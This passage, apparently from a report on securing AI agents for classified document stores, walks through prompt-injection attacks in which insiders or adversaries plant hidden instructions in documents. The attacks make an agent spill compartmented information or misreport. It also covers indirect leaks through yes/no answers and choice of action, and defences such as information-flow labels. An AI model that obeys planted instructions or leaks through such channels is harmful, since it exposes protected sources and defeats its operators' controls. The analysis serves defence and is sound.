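But Reyes doesn't need the internet to receive BRAVO material from Chen. The agent could put it in a shared folder, an email to a mixed distribution list, a calendar entry or a draft report. An agency can block every outside image without much inconvenience, but it can't block these channels entirely because people use them for ordinary work.

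The attacker needs an account in the same workspace, which Slack presented as a limitation, but this gives an agency little protection against insiders, who already have genuine accounts, as Jack Teixeira did. A person in Reyes's position could submit a Secret report with hidden instructions, wait for someone in BRAVO to retrieve it, and read the result in a workspace that both could open. The author's name on the report might deter some insiders, and it would help an investigator afterwards.

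Outsiders can get text onto an isolated network too, because agencies import documents. An intelligence agency is unusually exposed because it collects material written by its adversaries. A hostile intelligence service could put instructions in a document that it expected the agency to collect. Without an accomplice inside, the service would normally receive no data back, but the instructions could still cause a spill between compartments or lead the model to omit or misreport something.

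An outsider could not see whether the instructions had worked, so could not improve them by trial and error on the agency's system. But if the agency used a commercial model, the outsider could test them on the public version.

Isolation also makes flaws harder to find and fix. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak centrally, but an isolated copy of the same software would need its own update. Outside researchers found all three flaws by testing products they could use. Only cleared testers can do this on a classified network, so the lack of public reports of such attacks is weak evidence that classified systems resist them.

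### How often models follow planted instructions

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. The results below are for models from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They come from news coverage of its tests in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a later Decoder article and a VentureBeat article. Gray Swan is a security company that runs injection tests.

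| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
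| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so only rows from the same test are comparable. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had slightly higher rates than Opus 5, at 2.6 and 2.8 percent. These rates are far below the 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, although the attacks in that test may have been harder. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in September, may do better.

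Repeated attempts matter for a document store because an attacker may be able to plant many files. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent in ten attempts and 99 percent in 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Attempts therefore tend to fail together, probably because the model consistently resists some kinds of attack. This suggests that an agency has less to fear from a hundred copies of one planted text than from a few quite different ones.

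Resistance to prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks usually succeeded after enough attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an OpenAI model, which rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content. RAG also exposes the model to outside content. None of these figures comes from a test on classified or even classified-looking documents, so an agency would have to run its own tests.

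Products can add protection around the model. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 let through no attacks in a browser test, but only with Auto Mode switched on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. Blocking actions could help even when a hidden instruction has fooled the model. But saving a shipment summary in a shared workspace does not look dangerous unless the software can identify the BRAVO information in it.

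### Whether injection can be eliminated

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

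David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the retrieved passages as data, train the model to give them less weight or scan them for suspicious wording, but all of these measures add a distinction that the model does not itself make. He is particularly sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The EchoLeak email supports his view, because it got past a classifier by reading like normal business correspondence.

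He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Checking the right person's permissions fixes an ordinary confused deputy, but Chen's agent already does that. The agent is confused about who gave the instructions, which no permission check can determine.

There is also evidence that training and detection have worked better than this suggests. Willison (2026), who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote in June about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and said that the developers' training does appear to make attacks much harder. If each attempt had an independent 0.05 percent chance of success, there would have been about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The true rate for attacks like those was therefore probably lower.

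But a new kind of attack could succeed much more often than the 6,000 that failed. Willison still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The company also expected injection to persist when it released a specially trained model for its browser agent in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

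The two positions are compatible, because a success rate of 2 percent is a large improvement but does not eliminate the problem. A company might accept that rate for an assistant that drafts replies to customers. An agency faces attackers who will look for the 2 percent of attacks that succeed, and it cannot take back the name of a source once the wrong person has read it. For compartmented material, the NCSC's position is therefore the safer basis for a design, though better models also help.

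David C recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do even if the model is fooled, and logs that could reveal an attacker's failed attempts. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In Chen's case, the agent would lose access to BRAVO and the ability to save files in the workspace as soon as a passage from D4 entered the prompt, but it could still show Chen an answer.

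The rule would be very restrictive if applied to a whole archive, because much of what analysts read comes from people with no access. It also requires the index to record where each document came from, which D4's label does not show. A less drastic approach would let the agent keep its access but would block only the outputs whose labels do not suit their destination.

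## Tracking labels through the model: FIDES and information-flow control

Software must determine an output's label before it can block the output from a destination that the label doesn't permit. Information-flow control determines the label by attaching labels to data and carrying them through every computation. The idea comes from military computing in the 1970s, and Microsoft researchers applied it to AI agents in 2025 in a system called FIDES. The evidence on how well it works for agents comes from laboratory tests and simulations, none of them on classified systems.

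### From Bell and LaPadula to FIDES

In 1973 D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published a mathematical model of secure computing, which *Parallax* (2026) condenses to "no read up, no write down". The first half is the read rule that every search by Reyes or Chen has to satisfy. The second half limits where information can go afterwards. If a session has read material with combined level Ls and compartments Cs, it may write to a place with level Lw and compartments Cw only if:

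**Lw ≥ Ls and Cs ⊆ Cw**

A program working for a cleared user might copy secrets somewhere less protected, either because it has a fault or because someone tampered with it. The write rule blocks the copy whether or not the program is trustworthy, so it suits language models well.

In 1976 Dorothy Denning showed how to label information from several sources. She arranged labels in a lattice, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of ALPHA and BRAVO, for example, is the label that includes both compartments. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also draws on K. J. Biba's 1977 rule that untrusted data should not influence actions that require trusted data.

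*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which uses confidentiality labels to record who may read a piece of data and integrity labels to record whether the data is trusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it. Joining two labels combines their levels and compartments in the same way as the inherited label on a file generated from several sources, and the result is untrusted if either source is untrusted.

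The researchers also describe confidentiality labels as lists of permitted readers. The join of two labels is then the people on both lists. If Reyes and Chen may read D4 but only Chen may read D3, only Chen may read an answer that draws on both.

In an agent's loop, a model called the planner proposes each tool call, such as a search or an email, and the software carries it out. Before each call, FIDES can apply two checks:

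- **Trust.** An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- **Confidentiality.** Data goes to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination may read the data.

In FIDES's published design, the language model only proposes calls, and ordinary code decides whether to run them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that the model performs all of FIDES's enforcement, so an attacker who confuses the model can defeat it, but this does not match the published design.

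### Checking Chen's session

In the planted-file attack, D4 contains hidden instructions to put a BRAVO fact into a summary for the ALPHA workspace. The workspace has the label Top Secret, ALPHA. In a shortened version, Chen's agent reads only D4 and then D3:

| Moment | Session's label | Writing to the ALPHA workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Chen makes the request | Unclassified, trusted | Passes both checks |
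| The agent reads D4 | Secret, untrusted | Passes the confidentiality check, fails the trust check |
| The agent reads D3 | Top Secret, BRAVO, untrusted | Fails both checks |

BRAVO is not among the workspace's compartments, so the software does not save the summary, regardless of how D4's author worded the instructions or whether the model followed them. The same check would stop an agent that included the BRAVO fact by mistake.

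Microsoft's tests used a looser rule for tools that send data out, under which a call has to pass only one of the two checks (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). If the session is trusted, the software allows the call on the assumption that the user meant to send the data. A company might reasonably accept this, since its employees often decide what to send a client. But if Chen's agent read D3 without reading D4, the looser rule would let it post BRAVO text in the ALPHA workspace. Chen has no authority to release that text, so an agency would have to apply the confidentiality check to every write.

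FIDES also treats the user's messages as public and trusted unless somebody chooses another label. If Chen's question contains BRAVO information, the session should carry the BRAVO label from the start.

### Why an answer takes every source's label

A model given one passage from D1 and one from D3 might write "Shipments fell in March". If both passages mention March, the sentence could come from either. Even if only the D1 passage mentions it, the model may have chosen that fact over others because of something in the D3 passage. Comparing the sentence with the passages can't rule this out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore concludes that, for now, a model's output has to take the union of its inputs' labels, and FIDES follows the same rule.

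*GIF* (2026) describes a system intended to be more precise by estimating how strongly each prompt token influenced each output token. A BRAVO label could then apply only to the words that D3 influenced, but any underestimate of that influence would risk a spill.

Costa and colleagues describe a safer method, by Siddiqui and others, that identifies which inputs mattered to the first answer and then generates a new answer from those inputs alone. If the second prompt leaves out D3, the new answer cannot quote it. A small leak is still possible because the choice of inputs depended on the first answer, which did use D3.

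### How a session becomes too restricted

A session's label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads more. If each retrieved chunk independently has a 10 percent chance of coming from BRAVO, the chance that the session can still write to the ALPHA workspace is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, after ten chunks and 12 percent after 20. A system that puts ten chunks in each prompt reaches 20 with Chen's second question.

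Security researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it, without using a language model, in groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They marked some calls as sensitive and measured the share of all calls that either brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

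Labels spread less when agents could pass results directly to one another instead of through a central coordinator. In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through the coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with an ideal set of direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. Using more agents helped too, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190.

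None of these arrangements prevented the loss entirely, so Gregory and colleagues argue that agents also need declassification, a controlled way to remove restrictions. Their simulation had only two labels, sensitive and not sensitive. Compartments would probably make the loss worse, because a session that has read both ALPHA and BRAVO can write only where every reader is cleared for both.

### Hiding text from the planner

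FIDES avoids some label creep by keeping restricted text away from the planner. When a search returns text with a more restrictive label than the session's, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A second, isolated model can read the variable, but it has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023.

If Chen asks for a summary of D4 in the ALPHA workspace, the work proceeds as follows:

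1. The planner requests D4. The software stores the text as `doc_1` and shows the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise `doc_1`. The hidden instructions tell this model to search for D3, but it cannot search for anything.
3. The software stores the summary as `summary_1`, with D4's label.
4. The planner asks to save `summary_1` in the workspace. The planner has read nothing untrusted, and everyone in the workspace may read a Secret document with no compartments, so the software saves it.

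D4 can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hidden instructions could make the isolated model write an empty one. The summary could also repeat the hidden instructions, and another person's agent might then retrieve it from the workspace. The saved file therefore has to keep its untrusted label.

This design protects against untrusted content better than it protects secrets. It stops D4 from directing the planner, but an isolated model's summary of D3 is still BRAVO information and cannot go into the ALPHA workspace. The planner also sometimes needs a document's contents to choose the next step, for example when Chen asks the agent to schedule a meeting only if an email requests one.

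### Why short answers can still leak

For such cases, the isolated model can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. FIDES can include the format in the label, so a rule can treat a yes or no differently from free text. A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry a planted instruction, so an agency might let the planner see it and still count the session as trusted. Whoever wrote D4 could still make the answer wrong, however.

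Secrecy is harder to protect this way. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2^20), and a choice from a list of k items carries up to log2(k) bits. Even one bit may cause a spill, because the answer to "Does D3 report that the factory has closed?" is itself BRAVO information. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore states that checking an answer's format does not declassify it.

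An agent can also reveal a secret through its choice of action. Suppose the software has stored D1 and D2 in variables, and the planner then reads D3. The planner posts D1 in the ALPHA workspace if the factory has closed, and D2 if it is open. Both documents are allowed there, so their labels pass the confidentiality check. But anyone who knows this rule, such as the author of the planted instructions, can learn a BRAVO fact from which document appears.

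Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which blocks direct flows of data but not this indirect kind. The stronger property, noninterference, would in effect forbid any write to a less restricted place once the agent might have read restricted data. They consider that too restrictive for practical use, but Bell and LaPadula's write rule requires it for compartmented material. To comply, an agency would have to check the label of the whole session as well as the document's, and accept that more sessions will be unable to write where analysts want.

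### Human-approved release

A person can relax a label through endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, or declassification, which lowers the data's confidentiality level. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into their agent but left out declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to have a person approve each tool call that would send the data.

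A narrow approval limits the damage from a mistake. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each approval to release text can be used only once and covers a particular sender, recipient and text, drawn from particular versions of the sources. An agent approved to send one sentence about D3 could not use that approval to send another. The system cannot control what the recipient does with the text after receiving it.

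The approver must also have the authority to release the information. Chen's clicking "approve" does not entitle Reyes to BRAVO information, even if Chen is the one using the system. The request should go to D3's steward, who will take longer to answer. Where an agency can anticipate the need, a steward-approved summary with its own label is more convenient, because the agent can read it instead of D3 and the session never acquires the BRAVO label.

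People also make mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users who are often asked for approval start to approve requests without reading them. They add that an attacker might influence what the approval screen displays, and they leave the design of a safer screen to future work. Even a careful steward could miss a fact that the model had encoded in an innocent-looking sentence.

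### FIDES's benchmark results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 planted attacks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attack in its setting. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, both running on GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

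| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, even for the basic agent, so FIDES's advantage was in completing more tasks with the checks on. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84 percent of tasks without checks and 42 percent with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50 percent. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and widened FIDES's lead over the basic agent from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some failures were unavoidable under the rules. For example, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions,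 which the trust check forbids.

The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. This makes the zero weaker evidence for an agency, which could not count on its own labels to do the same.

The test also provides little evidence about compartments. FIDES hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, never because it was secret, and the researchers left out fixed-format answers because most of the tasks did not need them. The results are good evidence that trust labels can stop planted instructions, but they don't show how much work Chen could finish in sessions that read BRAVO files.

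### Fewer approvals: Prudentia

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, introduced Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. FIDES's planner does not receive the security rules and often proposes calls that the software blocks. Prudentia's planner receives the rules and the labels, and must justify opening a variable before doing so.

It can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an endorsement is riskier than an approval because it covers everything in the document. If Chen endorsed D4 after skimming it, the hidden instructions would become trusted too.

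On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of tasks and needed about 19 human decisions across all the tasks it completed. FIDES completed 75.7 percent and needed about 37. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent and FIDES 50.1 percent.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. Planted instructions diverted a basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of tests, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks were easy to protect, though, because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post, which it could do without reading the untrusted text. The researchers also assumed that people would approve every legitimate request and refuse every attack, so the experiments did not measure confirmation fatigue.

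### Recovering from a blocked action: APPA

When FIDES blocks a call, the planner has to find an alternative on its own. APPA (Kravchenko et al., 2026) instead returns a list of permitted remedies, such as completing a missing prerequisite or asking an official who could approve that one call.

The agent can also open a temporary branch, a copy of the session that starts with the same label. The branch reads D4, returns an answer in a fixed format and disappears, so D4's text never enters the main session. Any external action the branch took, such as sending an email, is not undone. The agency has to decide in advance whether to treat the branch's answer as trusted, or as suitable for more readers than its sources.

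APPA also checks the label that a call would produce. Some tools read and send in one step, like a test tool that opened a confidential ledger and emailed it to an outsider. Checking only the session's current label would allow this call, because the session has not read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before any data leaves.

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote 20 office scenarios and ran them repeatedly with three models. APPA completed 535 of 600 runs, or 89 percent, and no attack succeeded. In tests with one model, removing the list of remedies cut completion from 88 to 35 percent, and removing branches cut it to 56.5 percent. Security was no worse in either case, so the higher completion rate came from giving the agent a legitimate way to continue.

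Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 percent of the same scenarios, and 26 to 35 percent of attacks against them succeeded. These results are not a fair measure of FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues set up its rules themselves and did not cover several things that the scenarios tested, such as exact recipients and the order of approvals. The comparison mostly shows how much the results depend on the rules that an organisation writes.

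### Agents that remember: SPA

An agent that keeps notes between sessions could read D3 on Monday and write to the ALPHA workspace on Tuesday. If the notes lose their labels between sessions, Tuesday's session starts without D3's label and the check allows the write. In August 2026, Girrens and Wang published SPA, which stores each result with its label and restores the label when the agent uses the result again. The planner sees a description of the stored result but not its text.

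SPA's planner writes a complete plan before the agent reads anything new, and the software checks the whole plan before running any of it. The check also blocks some indirect leaks. If a step depends on whether the factory has closed, it takes the label of the document that contains the answer, so a plan to post D1 or D2 depending on the contents of D3 would fail the check.

On AgentDojo, 0.4 percent of 949 attacks succeeded against SPA without label checks, and none succeeded with them. The checks reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent in a version that spread each task over several requests. Because so few attacks succeeded without the checks, the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the checks would stop a determined attacker. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models now resist its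 attacks without any protection. Girrens and Wang also note that the benchmark barely tests the delayed attacks that SPA is meant to stop.

Most of the rejected plans failed the trust check, usually because they passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. The confidentiality check alone keeps BRAVO text out of the ALPHA workspace. Costa and colleagues note that it limits the effect of an injection without preventing one. An agency mainly concerned with spills could therefore apply the confidentiality check everywhere and reserve the trust check for actions such as deleting files or changing permissions. Chen would then get more done, but would also see more summaries distorted by planted files.

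### Wrong labels

All these systems rely on correct labels. If D3 lacks its BRAVO label, Chen's session never acquires BRAVO and the software allows the summary to be saved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels among the components that must work for the security argument to hold. Even correct source labels are not always enough, because joining them misses information that becomes classified only by compilation.

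Label tracking also makes over-labelling more harmful. In an ordinary search, a chunk wrongly labelled BRAVO is only missing from Reyes's results, but when Chen's agent reads it, the whole session becomes BRAVO. If 1 percent of chunks are wrongly labelled, independently of one another, a session that reads 50 chunks has a 39 percent chance of picking up at least one needless restriction.

Broad labels cause similar trouble. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SEAgent, a mandatory access control system, which means the software imposes rules that the agent cannot change. The rules are based on attributes, as in ABAC. SEAgent draws a graph of which documents, tools and agents have passed information to one another, and looks for forbidden paths. One rule stops an agent that has read an untrusted database from using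 any tool above low sensitivity.

In tests with instructions planted in retrieved text, 50 to 80 percent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues were testing what SEAgent can do "given proper labels", so a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

SEAgent gives a whole database one label. If D4 made the agency's store untrusted, Chen's agent could not use a sensitive tool after reading any file in it, including D1. Other features of SEAgent also suit a business better than an agency. It allows any action that no rule forbids, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap, and it lets users permanently permit a path it has flagged. A classified system should refuse by default and leave exceptions to someone with authority over the information.

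### No test with real compartments

None of the published tests uses real compartments. Gregory and colleagues used two labels, SEAgent separates general from personal data, and FIDES and APPA use lists of readers. A list of readers can represent a compartment, since BRAVO is in effect a list of the people admitted to it. But the lists in these tests came from sources such as email recipients, whereas an agency has many overlapping compartments whose membership changes during sessions.

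*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) comes closest to government markings. This software for personal AI assistants combines ranked levels, compartments and release restrictions, and includes a preset of US government levels. It passed 261 tests of its individual parts and 95 simulated attacks. However, it assumes a single user who holds the organisation's highest applicable level of trust, so the tests had no equivalent of Reyes. Metere stresses that it is not an accredited product.

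An agency could fill much of this gap without exposing secrets. It could write several thousand synthetic reports with invented compartments, give test users different combinations of access, and plant instructions in some of the files. It would need to count how often protected facts reached the wrong workspace, including through choices and yes-or-no answers. It should also count how often analysts had nowhere to save work from a legitimate session, because those who meet that problem every day are likely to start retyping results by hand.
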